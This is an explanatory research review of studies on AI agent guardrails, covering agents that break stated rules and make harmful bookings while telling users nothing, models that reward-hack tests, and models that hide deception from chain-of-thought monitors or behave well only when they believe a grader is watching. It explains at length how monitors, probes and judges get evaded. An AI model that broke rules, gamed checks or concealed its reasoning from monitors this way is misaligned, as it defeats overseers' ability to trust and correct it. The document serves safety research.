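Agents sometimes lack the tools to follow good advice. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents given guidelines against overstepping their task did worse in several categories than agents without them, probably because the guidelines called for small, careful edits while the agents had only general-purpose tools, such as one that overwrites a whole file. Adding narrower tools, including one that changes a single function, made the guidelines more useful.

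### Where the warning appears

Whether an agent follows a rule can depend heavily on where it reads the rule, even when the wording is the same. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. In one task, a payment needs two signatures but has only one. The agents broke the rule 4.7% of the time when the user stated it in the request, and 32.2% of the time when it was in a company document that the task pointed to.

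Telling agents to keep going until they finished the task raised these figures to 8.5% and 43.6%. The agents also received up to six reminders to continue if they stopped early, but half of the additional violations came before any reminder. Under this pressure to finish, the models differed widely, with GLM 5.3 breaking 1.0% of the rules it found in documents and gpt-oss-120b breaking 89.7%.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a computer and make bookings for other people. In one task, a client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, but the spa session the agent has to book uses a hot tub at 40 °C. The two facts appear on different screens. The researchers added a single sentence stating both facts and varied where it appeared. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the harmful booking.

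| Where the sentence appears | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| In an email the agent reads on screen | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| In the user's instruction, quoting the email | 14.4% | 1.9% |
| In the user's instruction, as the user's own note | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Agents' responses to a warning depended on whether it was part of the instruction or appeared on the screen. Who gave the warning made little difference. This may be a problem for guardrails that return warnings as tool output, because agents may treat these warnings as background information. Placing warnings where the user's instructions go could make them more effective.

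The strongest proprietary models depended less on the warning. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs even when nobody pointed out the danger. Some of that safety came from making fewer bookings overall, since three of the five configurations completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless ones.

### Wording and timing

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) compared a warning about a legal hold on a document with a plain description of the same facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro always held back when given the warning and never when given only the facts. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time with the warning and 48% with only the facts. However, the comparison used only seven cases, and the pattern largely disappeared in a second set of tasks, where DeepSeek showed no difference and Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more careful when given the plain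 facts.

An exception in a rule may weaken it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents had access to revoked permissions as well as current rules. They broke the rule against deleting backups in 46.1% of trials, compared with 4.6% for four other rules. Only the backup rule allowed an exception, which required written approval from the chief information security officer. However, the revoked text in that scenario also included a statement that it took precedence, so the exception may not be the cause. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that agents most often broke rules by using an emergency option after the normal route failed, even though the conditions for using it weren't met.

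General reminders help less than specific ones. When Zhou and colleagues told the agent to look for anything on the screen that made an action unsafe, harmful bookings fell by about 22 points, both with and without reasoning, but remained far more common than when the user named the danger. Asking the agent just before the final click whether it should go ahead reduced harmful bookings by only 5.3 points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. The question worked better when the important fact was on the current page. Agents rarely took account of something they had read several screens earlier.

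### Why agents recognise a danger and go ahead

In many of these failures, the agent knew about the problem. Lee and colleagues found that when agents were under pressure to finish, 98.3% of their violations of document rules happened after the rule had appeared on their screen. In 87 of 98 such violations sampled, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. Agents most often justified the violation by citing the user's goal. One of Zhou and colleagues' agents stated the conflict in at least 81% of its harmful runs, then confirmed the booking and usually told the user nothing.

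In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three open models. They showed each model the same situation twice, asking it once whether to allow or block an action and once to choose its next action. Sometimes a model answered "block" but still preferred that action as its next step.

The model does not appear to lose information about the danger before it acts. A simple classifier trained on its internal activations during the safety question could still detect the danger from its activations when it chose an action.

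Chen and colleagues then changed the model's activations directly. A change that pushed the model firmly towards answering "block" shifted its preference between actions only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as a change aimed at the action itself. The parts of the model that judge an action seem to have only a weak influence on the parts that choose one, so a guardrail that improves an agent's judgement may not improve its behaviour.

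The experiment measured preferences among a fixed list of actions in models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, so larger agents may behave differently. It also gives weak support for warnings, because in one of the three models the preferred action changed a lot when the written verdict switched between "allow" and "block". Text the model has already produced may guide its action in a way that an internal judgement does not.

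### What defenders of warnings can reply

Zhao and colleagues arguably tested a weak form of warning. The agent had to ask for it. The adviser had no special training and, in the main experiment, was the same model as the agent. A trained guardrail that gives specific feedback without being asked can do much better, as Sun and colleagues found with TRIAD. The review *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that ToolSafe, which also leaves the agent some discretion, reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average.

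A useful warning can also be short. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested ways to redirect agents that had carried out an attacker's instruction, and found that a brief written reminder worked better than adjusting the model's internal activations. The reminder also did little harm to ordinary work. In 32 situations with no attack, the agent still called a tool every time and chose the same function 94% of the time.

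Another reply draws on *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), which argues that replacing an answer with a fixed refusal can suppress useful behaviour, especially when the guardrail and the model apply different standards for what is acceptable. A warning lets the agent use information that the guardrail lacks.

That advantage depends on whether the agent can tell a good warning from a bad one. Xiao planted false compliance notices in documents, which stopped Gemini 3 Flash from doing 9.8% of its legitimate tasks. With a prompt to put caution first, the figure was 86.3%. Making agents more obedient to warnings can therefore give attackers an easy way to stop the agents' work.

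Xiao also tried labelling each piece of text with how far the agent should trust its source, and telling the agent to check a warning against official records before acting on it. On a smaller set of 15 tasks, this approach raised Gemini's completion rate from 13% under the cautious prompt to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. The labels were correct because the experimenter supplied them, and a real system would need a reliable way to produce them.

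Developers can train the agent as well as the guardrail. Elkoussy and Perez used their rule checker's score as part of the reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. The model learned to follow the procedure without a warning at each step, but this kind of training rewards it for satisfying the checker as well as for following the rule.

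## Whether penalties and warnings teach agents to hide

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for passing a set of tests and loses 2 points when a monitor catches it cheating. If cheating always passes the tests and the monitor catches it 90% of the time, cheating attempts earn 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points on average. Honest attempts that succeed 30% of the time earn 0.3, so training should favour honesty. But if the monitor catches one style of cheating only 20% of the time, that style earns 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, twice as much as honest work.

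Training can produce that style even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the update makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. When a cheating attempt escapes the monitor by luck, the update also reinforces whatever set it apart from the attempts that the monitor caught.

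### Where the concern comes from

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues raised this concern in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act, and a monitor that can read it detects misbehaviour much more easily. But the reasoning may not stay informative if the monitor's verdict affects the reward. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding that training a model directly against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to keep the unwanted behaviour while making it harder to see.

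Penalising only what the model does, and not its reasoning, may not be enough to prevent concealment. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori, Marks and colleagues, published at ICLR 2026, as evidence that penalties on outputs can also obscure the reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the same weights produce both, so a habit learned in one can affect the other. Anwar and colleagues cite another study in which this kind of concealment also appeared in tasks the model had not trained on.

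### Training against a monitor in three environments

Wong and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how a monitor's verdict should be used in training. They built three environments in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learns to exploit a flaw in the reward without a prompt encouraging it.

| Environment | What the designers wanted | What the reward also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Programs that pass every test | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
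| Medical chat | Answers that agree with a physician's | Half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess |
| Biographies | Detailed, accurate, well-written paragraphs | Double credit for detail, including invented facts |

They ran every setting ten times, each time with the training data in a different order. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors could use only its answers or internal activations. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations. The other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the answer and scores it from 0 to 10.

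In the first attempt, each answer the monitor flagged received a fixed penalty as large as the reward for a correct program. In the coding environment, models still learned to cheat in most runs. Training with the judge left the models only slightly better at programming than before, and training with the probe left them slightly worse.

A model can escape a probe by cheating in ways that the probe already had trouble recognising, or its activations can change so that the same text gets a lower score. Wong and colleagues measure the second effect, which they call representation drift, by scoring one answer twice:

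drift = score from the trained model's activations − score from the original model's activations

If an answer would have scored 0.7 before training and scores 0.4 afterwards, the drift is −0.3. Drift averaged −0.24 in the runs with the basic probe. The model always learned to cheat first, by using the probe's existing blind spots, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become its usual behaviour. Testing a probe only at the end of training would not reveal this order, and could suggest that the drift had caused the cheating.

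Judges lost accuracy too. In the first three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34% on the same answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a second judge kept in reserve will detect what the first one misses.

### How much the monitor should affect the reward

A penalty has to be large enough to discourage cheating, but a very large one can turn training into an exercise in lowering the monitor's score. Wong and colleagues capture this with a measure called monitor reward dominance. It is the average, over the first 20 training steps, of

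|penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|)

In the coding environment, a program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 for passing the tests. If nearly all programs compile and 20% pass, the average reward is about 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.1. If the monitor flags 10% of the answers and each flag subtracts 3.0, the average penalty is 0.3, and dominance is roughly 0.3 / 1.1 = 0.27. Doubling either the penalty or the number of flagged answers doubles the dominance.

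Wong and colleagues varied the dominance by changing the size of the penalty (half, equal to or double the correctness reward), the threshold for a flag, and what happened to a flagged answer:

| Response to a suspicious answer | What training receives | Outcome with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional penalty | A deduction that grows with the monitor's score | At double size, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers |
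| Thresholded penalty | A fixed deduction for any score above the threshold | At the standard settings, most runs still cheated, and activations drifted |
| Screening | Nothing, because the answer is dropped | No drift, but cheating continued |

Across the settings, higher dominance was associated with fewer runs that cheated or collapsed (r = −0.65) and, much more weakly, with more drift (r = −0.24, where the minus sign means that scores fell further). Small or infrequent penalties did not lead to concealment, but only because the model learned to cheat openly despite the occasional deduction.

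The collapsed runs are an extreme case of satisfying the monitor. When nearly every answer receives some penalty, an answer that makes no attempt at the problem can receive a higher reward than a failed honest attempt, because the monitor finds nothing suspicious in it, and training then favours giving up. Only 12 of the 670 runs in the study collapsed, and a few of those did so for other reasons.

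### When honest work pays better than cheating

Wong and colleagues give an example with a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time, which they made by randomly flipping 10% of the true labels. With this monitor, an honest attempt earns more on average than a cheating attempt (about 1.25 versus 0.8).

They do not say how accurate a monitor has to be before this is true, but the reward terms allow a calculation. Let a be the monitor's accuracy and s the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. A successful cheat compiles and passes the tests, earning 3.5, and receives the penalty of 3.0 with probability a. Its average reward is

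cheating = 3.5 − 3a

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 if it succeeds, and the monitor wrongly penalises it with probability 1 − a. Its average reward is

honesty = 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

Setting the two equal gives

a = 1 − s/2

Wong and colleagues put s at about 35% around the time cheating starts to rise sharply, so the break-even accuracy is 82.5%. At a = 0.9, the formulas give 0.8 and 1.25, as in their example.

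This assumes that the monitor wrongly flags 10% of all honest attempts, whether or not they succeed, an assumption that reproduces Wong and colleagues' figure of 1.25. They describe the penalties as falling on 10% of correct attempts, but if failed attempts were never penalized, honesty would earn about 1.45, and the break-even accuracy would be about 74%.

Real monitors don't make both kinds of error equally often, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. If p is the share of cheating that the monitor catches and q the share of honest work that it flags, then honesty pays when

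λ(p − q) > 1 − s

where λ is the penalty as a multiple of the reward for success. In the coding environment λ was 1, so the monitor had to flag cheating at least 65 percentage points more often than honest work. The next table applies this to the simulated monitors and to the two real ones, using their error rates before training.

| Monitor | Cheating caught | Honest work flagged | Cheating earns | Honesty earns |
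|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Basic probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Basic judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

By this calculation, before the model had learned to evade anything, cheating was already the better choice under the probe and about as good as not cheating under the judge. Some of what looks like learned evasion may therefore be a sensible response to a penalty that was too weak for the monitor it was used with.

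Average incentives can't be the whole explanation. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy offered worse incentives than the judge but suppressed cheating at least as well. Its errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn. The judge's errors were consistent, so an attempt that fooled it once was likely to fool it again. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's robustness may matter more than its accuracy before training. Results from four judges with similar scores on a fixed test are consistent with this, because the more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the weaker Qwen3 235B.

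The formula also suggests that easier problems should help, since the break-even accuracy falls as s rises. It would be 90% for problems the model solves 20% of the time and about 76% for those it solves 49% of the time. Wong and colleagues found less cheating on easier problems. Even with no monitor, the model learned to cheat in only 60% of runs on the easy set, compared with every run on the hard set.

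### Why screening did not end the cheating

Screening did not fully resolve the trade-off. It keeps some answers out of training, so those answers can't earn a penalty that the model would learn to avoid. Screening with probes eliminated representation drift, but the model still learned to cheat in ways that the probe missed. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

Wong and colleagues used the true labels to screen out every successful cheat, but 4 of the 10 runs still learned to cheat. Their labels counted an answer as reward hacking only if it replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests but were also correct stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so the model kept learning to replace the tests. Screening only removed examples, whereas a penalty would have discouraged the model somewhat from replacing the tests.

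*hacktrace* makes the same distinction between attempted and successful cheating when training monitors. In tasks where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful cheats were poor at recognising attempts. Given one attempted cheat and one honest answer to the same problem, they scored the cheat higher between 13% and 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Monitors trained on attempts did so at least 96% of the time. A developer who screens therefore has to define the unwanted behaviour more broadly than successful cheating.

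Screening can also create its own incentive. Cursor found that Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Wong and colleagues recommend screening with probes and setting a low threshold so that the screening also removes most of the attempts. They tested this and their other suggestions in the remaining environments. In medical chat, the basic probe had no effect on the model's tendency to agree with patients' wrong guesses. The improved probe reduced that tendency by 22.4 percentage points, back to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by 1.2 points. In the biography task, the basic judge had no effect on the rate of invented detail, but a more capable judge with a lower threshold cut it by 86.2 points. The improved probe cut it by only 9 points. That probe had caught 68% of the invented biographies in its validation data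 but only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

### False alarms can teach concealment too

A low threshold is also risky. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to cheat, and its answers looked normal throughout. But the probe falsely flagged about 60% of them at the start, and the model's activations gradually shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing.

The probe had stopped wrongly flagging an honest model, but when Wong and colleagues tested it on recorded examples of cheating, the share it detected had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the model had later started to cheat, the probe would have missed about half of the cheating. Penalties for innocent work can therefore make an honest agent harder to monitor by pushing it away from whatever the monitor reacts to. This happened in a single run, so its frequency is unknown.

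It also means that a falling flag rate during training is ambiguous. The model may be becoming honest, or the monitor may be losing its ability to detect dishonesty. A developer needs an independent check to tell which, such as the drift measurement or a sample of answers that people have labelled.

### Penalties that worked

*hacktrace* provides the best counter-evidence. Its monitor reads the internal states a model computes while writing code. Without a penalty, 95.9% of the passing answers from Qwen3-14B were cheats. With a penalty of λ = 10, the figure was 4.0%, and 37.6% of all attempts passed honestly. The monitor remained accurate after training, ranking a cheating answer above an honest one 99.3% of the time on the trained model's own answers.

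The size of the penalty mattered in experiments with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Without a penalty, 81.6% of passing answers on one set of problems were cheats. The share was 81.3% with λ = 0.5, 29.8% with λ = 1 and 2.7% with λ = 10. Further training with λ = 1 brought the share down to zero.

The size of the penalties may explain why this result looks like the opposite of Wong and colleagues' result with their probe. The *hacktrace* penalty was ten times the reward for success. If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, honest work has the higher expected reward under that penalty as long as the monitor scores cheating at least 7 percentage points higher than honest work. With Wong and colleagues' standard penalty, the gap had to be 65 points, but their probe's gap was about 41.

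The monitors were also trained on different data. Wong and colleagues trained their basic probe on general examples of deception, whereas the *hacktrace* monitor was trained on the same kind of cheating it had to detect. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of the actual loophole, it suppressed cheating too. But it still produced drift in runs that had not supplied its training examples, so it may have been less successful than the cheating rate suggests.

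*hacktrace* also describes a monitor that failed after the model was trained against it. This monitor, based on word frequencies, ranked cheating above honest work 96% of the time at the start, but only 14% of the time after 240 training steps. By then, it gave low scores to 339 of 344 cheating answers, and cheating had returned and accounted for 46% of the passing answers in training. The monitor that reads internal states, which had no role in that run, flagged 96% of the cheats. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the reserve judges did badly because they read the same text as the judge they were backing up. A reserve monitor probably works best if it uses a different kind of evidence from the main monitor.

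The *hacktrace* results are limited because the prompts told the model that shortcuts were acceptable. With a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of attempts took shortcuts. The runs also lasted just 120 to 360 steps, and a more capable model or one trained for longer might still get past the monitor.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers of the largest models try to avoid the problem by keeping the chain of thought away from the grading models, but they have not always succeeded. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function in three Anthropic models: Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI later found that graders had read the reasoning during part of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

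OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough pressure on the reasoning to damage monitorability, and still aims not to grade reasoning.

In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI and said that the company's investigation removed about 80% of the concern. A standard measure of monitorability had stayed fairly constant, and seeing the reasoning did not noticeably change the graders' scores.

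The remaining concern is about rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose that in one in a thousand of those, the model mentioned a goal its developers would not want, and the grader marked it down. That would be about 15 attempts in every million, too few to noticeably change a general measure. But the scale of training is so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer thought this unlikely, at perhaps 3%, and thought the reasoning would probably still reveal an actual attempt to do harm. But developers might lose early evidence that a model has a goal it hasn't yet acted on.

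Redwood Research also warns that training on outputs can affect the reasoning, and that a new model that learns from an older model's outputs may inherit its habits.

### Models that side with the grader

Training can also produce a model that behaves well only because it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Such a model hides nothing, and under observation it looks the same as one that has accepted the rule.

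Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents with opposite claims. According to one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. According to the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

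| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed about the grader. The trend was similar on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average effect of its beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

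Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader, so their result is relevant to penalties. A model like the late version of o3 would respond very well to a penalty, and a developer could easily conclude that it had learned the boundary. But its behaviour could change if it believed that nobody was checking, or that the monitor was checking for something else. More training on penalised examples may not fix this, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards already earns full reward. The experiment does not show that penalties in particular cause the problem, because the training run rewarded capabilities. Released models also go through safety training that these versions never had.

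### Concealment without a penalty

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by changing the models' beliefs about the grader. In *Training on Documents about Monitoring Leads to CoT Obfuscation* (2026), Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested whether a description of a monitor could be enough to make a model hide.

They first trained models on documents that taught them to hide known product defects from customers. They then made two versions of each model. They trained the control on further documents about the same behaviour, and the other version on documents saying that a monitor checks the chain of thought for signs of deception and that detection leads to shutdown. Both versions were trained on the same number of documents, none of which contained an example of concealed reasoning, and neither version was ever penalised.

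In all eight models, undetected deception was more common in the version that knew about the monitor. For gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of the cases in which the product had a defect. The breakdown over all cases, including those with no defect, is more informative:

| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Deceived and detected | Deceived and undetected | Total deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.7% | 1.7% | 46.4% |
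| Told about the monitor and shutdown | 12.0% | 25.7% | 37.7% |

The threat may have deterred some deception, since the total fell by about nine percentage points. But the monitor caught 96% of the deception by the control and only 32% of the deception by the version given the threat. A developer who looked only at the monitor's reports would have concluded that deception had fallen by almost three quarters.

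The effect was smaller when the task needed more reasoning. In a second experiment, models had to construct a complete command to send out credentials. Detection fell by 7.4% on the turns where gpt-oss-120b did this, compared with 22.5% on other turns. A model apparently has more trouble leaving something out of its reasoning when it needs that reasoning to act. Models that were better at following instructions about how to reason also concealed more (r = 0.80 across the eight models).

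Knowledge of the monitor also made a later penalty less effective. Haskins and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b on coding problems with a loophole, using a monitor that penalised any reasoning about exploiting the loophole. The versions that had read about the monitor learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster than the controls.

One commenter on the study suggested a less sinister explanation. The model's instructions already prohibited it from revealing internal information to outsiders, and it may have extended this rule to a channel that it now believed outsiders could read. Haskins and colleagues say that the model may have learned only to avoid certain subjects. Either explanation would weaken the result as evidence of strategic deception, but the monitor would still miss the same cases.

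The more important limitation is that the researchers had already trained these models to deceive. The experiment shows that a deceptive model can learn from a description of its monitor how to hide, but it doesn't show that reading one would make an honest model deceptive. The documents also contained much more concentrated information about monitoring than ordinary training text does.

*Out of Context Obfuscation* found that information alone was not enough for its models, which had learned to hide adverse findings about drugs, to evade a probe. They evaded it only when they had learned both a concrete strategy and a strong incentive to use it. This may be because models have more control over what they write than over their activations. Control over writing also varies. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress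 information when told to.

### Reversing learned concealment

If concealment were permanent, a single badly designed penalty could ruin a model for monitoring. Anwar and colleagues found that further training can undo much of it. Their method rewards reasoning that is informative about what the model goes on to do. For a prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. An output o that followed reasoning z earns

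(1/length of o) × [log π(o | x, z) − log of the average of π(o | x, zₖ) over all n chains]

Suppose a program has a probability of 0.4 given its own chain of thought and 0.1 on average across all the chains written for that problem. The difference in log probability is log 4, about 1.39, before dividing by length. If the reasoning is vague enough to fit all the programs equally well, the difference is zero. The method concentrates on the least informative chains. It also limits how far the model can change the output that follows a given chain, to make it less likely to develop a private code.

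This training uses no monitor, so the model gets no signal about how to evade one. Anwar and colleagues tried it on a coding model that had learned, under pressure from a monitor, to conceal its cheating, and on a reproduction of Haskins and colleagues' deceptive customer-service model.

| Model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
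| Customer service | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The "caught" columns give the share of the remaining misbehaviour that a monitor detected. False alarms on the coding task rose slightly, from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain, because a comparison model rewarded only for length wrote about as much, but the monitor caught 3.9% of its cheating.

Both models also misbehaved less, although the training did not specify which behaviour was wrong. On the coding task, the model improved mainly because it switched to reasoning that already led to correct programs.

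After the repair, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the coding model's remaining cheats, and Anwar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the gains survive further training. A developer who went back to penalising a repaired model with the same monitor might have to repair it again.

### Warnings and blocks in a running agent

None of these experiments tests a warning that an agent receives mid-task, and there are reasons to expect such a warning to cause less concealment. The agent's weights don't change during the session, so the slow selection that produced drift in Wong and colleagues' runs can't occur. The agent also gets only a few tries. TRIAD ends a run after three requests for revision at the same step, whereas each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs gave the model about 100,000 attempts.

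The wording of a warning may also matter. A note that a draft contains personal identifiers describes a problem with the draft, which the agent can most simply fix by removing them, whereas a note that a monitor will shut the agent down if it finds identifiers presents getting caught as the problem. Haskins and colleagues' documents were of the second kind. They combined a description of the monitor with a threat, so their results can't show which of the two caused the harm, but the probe experiment suggests that an incentive is an important part of it. A developer can usually leave the threat out of a warning and still give the agent everything it needs to fix its work.

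Blocking an action and giving a reason has a different weakness, because the agent learns what the monitor noticed and is invited to try again. An agent that wants to finish the task could use the reason to find a version of the action that the monitor allows, whether or not it is safer. Codex's rule against pursuing the same outcome indirectly is meant to prevent this, but an agent can still break a rule in its prompt.

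The risk grows if the developer later trains on the recorded sessions, because a guardrail that only blocks and explains during deployment can then act as a penalty. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and a session that ends in a block earns 0. An action that the monitor blocks with probability p then earns 1 − p on average, the same as if the developer had subtracted 1 point for detection. Training on those rewards would favour actions that the monitor lets through.

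## Whether agents recover after an intervention

An intervention can stop a harmful action and still leave the agent in a dangerous situation. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed. If a guardrail blocks the agent's steering commands, the car keeps moving, and blocking them can itself cause the crash.

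Recovery depends on when the intervention comes and what the agent can still do at that point. An agent that learns of a problem before it edits any files can write a better plan, but a better plan won't restore the data if the agent has already deleted the only backup.

### What half a second costs

One of Pandya and colleagues' figures describes a car travelling at 10 m/s with an obstacle 10.05 m away. Their simulated car can only steer, but braking makes the effect of timing easier to calculate. Suppose the obstacle is straight ahead and the car can brake but not steer. To stop from speed v within distance d, it needs a constant deceleration of

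v² / (2d)

With 10.05 m to go, the car must brake at 100 / 20.1, or about 5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. If the warning arrives half a second later, the car has covered another 5 m and has 5.05 m left, so it needs 100 / 10.1, or about 9.9 m/s². That is close to the limit for a good car on a dry road, and on a wet road the car would probably hit the obstacle.

Half a second is also the length of one decision step in the simulation. A monitor that flags an action only if the next step ends in a collision would approve driving on at 10.05 m, because the car would still be 5.05 m from the obstacle when the step ended. It would also approve the next step, which leaves a gap of 5 cm, and flag the third. All three judgments are correct about the next half second, but the flag comes too late, because stopping in time would then require braking at 1,000 m/s².

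These figures ignore steering, which could save a car that can no longer brake in time. But after some point steering can't help either, and a monitor that looks only one step ahead can miss that point too.

### How ReGuard learns where escape is still possible

Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, estimates whether any course of action could still avoid failure. It starts from a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far a state s is from failure and becomes negative once failure has happened. For the car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. The safety value of a state is then

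V(s) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ(sₜ) ]

A state's value is the closest the agent would come to failure from that state if it did everything it could to avoid failing. States with a value of zero or more make up the safe set. From a state with a negative value, the agent will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

A shopping task shows how an agent can leave the safe set without any visible mistake. The agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. In one run, the cart held seven items worth $469.89, and an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. After the second removal it could still have succeeded, because removing the three most expensive remaining items would have left $31.46. After the third it could not, because the lowest total it could reach with its last two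 removals was $50.99, even though every removal had lowered the total. It went to checkout with $118.98 worth of items in the cart.

To judge a proposed action, ReGuard needs to know what it would lead to. Let s′ be the state that follows action a, and a′ any action available there. Then

Q(s, a) = min { ℓ(s′), max Q(s′, a′) }

Because of the minimum, a gets a negative score if even the best continuation from s′ ends in a crash, even if a's immediate result is harmless. ReGuard lets the agent's action run if Q is positive. Otherwise it uses its fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest Q. This works like a shield that replaces unsafe actions, except that ReGuard learns from text descriptions instead of an exact model of the environment.

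Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard by reinforcement learning in simulation, using a slightly discounted version of this formula. A single fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B model provides both the monitor and the fallback, so the monitor learns to intervene while this particular fallback can still help.

### What happened when the monitor and the fallback learned separately

In the driving test, the controllers first drove by themselves, with no other agent to correct.

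| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference controller that knows the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the reference controller, although it had only a text description of the road. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were not trained for the task, and newer models might do much better.

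Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three Llama agents of different sizes and compared it with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier. They retrained LlamaGuard for driving, labeling an action unsafe only if the next state was a failure. When LlamaGuard flagged an action, the run stopped.

LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash. A real car would not have stopped instantly when the classifier raised a flag. Agents with LlamaGuard reached the goal no more often than agents with no guardrail, while ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents. The comparison therefore supports ReGuard over this particular way of training and using LlamaGuard.

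In the more revealing test, Pandya and colleagues gave LlamaGuard a fallback, another policy they had trained to copy the reference controller's choices. This policy reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it drove from the start, but it hardly improved the success rate as a fallback because LlamaGuard handed over control too late for it to do much. A developer who adds a good recovery procedure to an existing monitor may see just as little improvement if the monitor looks only one step ahead.

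ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It correctly approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback could keep the car safe, but it caught only 56% of those after which the fallback failed.

The other experiments give weaker support. ReGuard brought the shopping cart under budget in seven of eight cases, compared with four or five for the untrained Llama models, but GPT-4o also did so in seven cases without special training. In a third experiment, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% with an ordinary driver, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with one that responded only to urgent advice. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so this experiment tested how well ReGuard could persuade the driver, not how well it could find the correct action itself.

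ReGuard also needs a simulator that reports when something has gone wrong. Such a simulator is easy to build for a car on a small track but much harder to build for an agent that works across a company's email, files and databases.

### Intervening on an estimated probability

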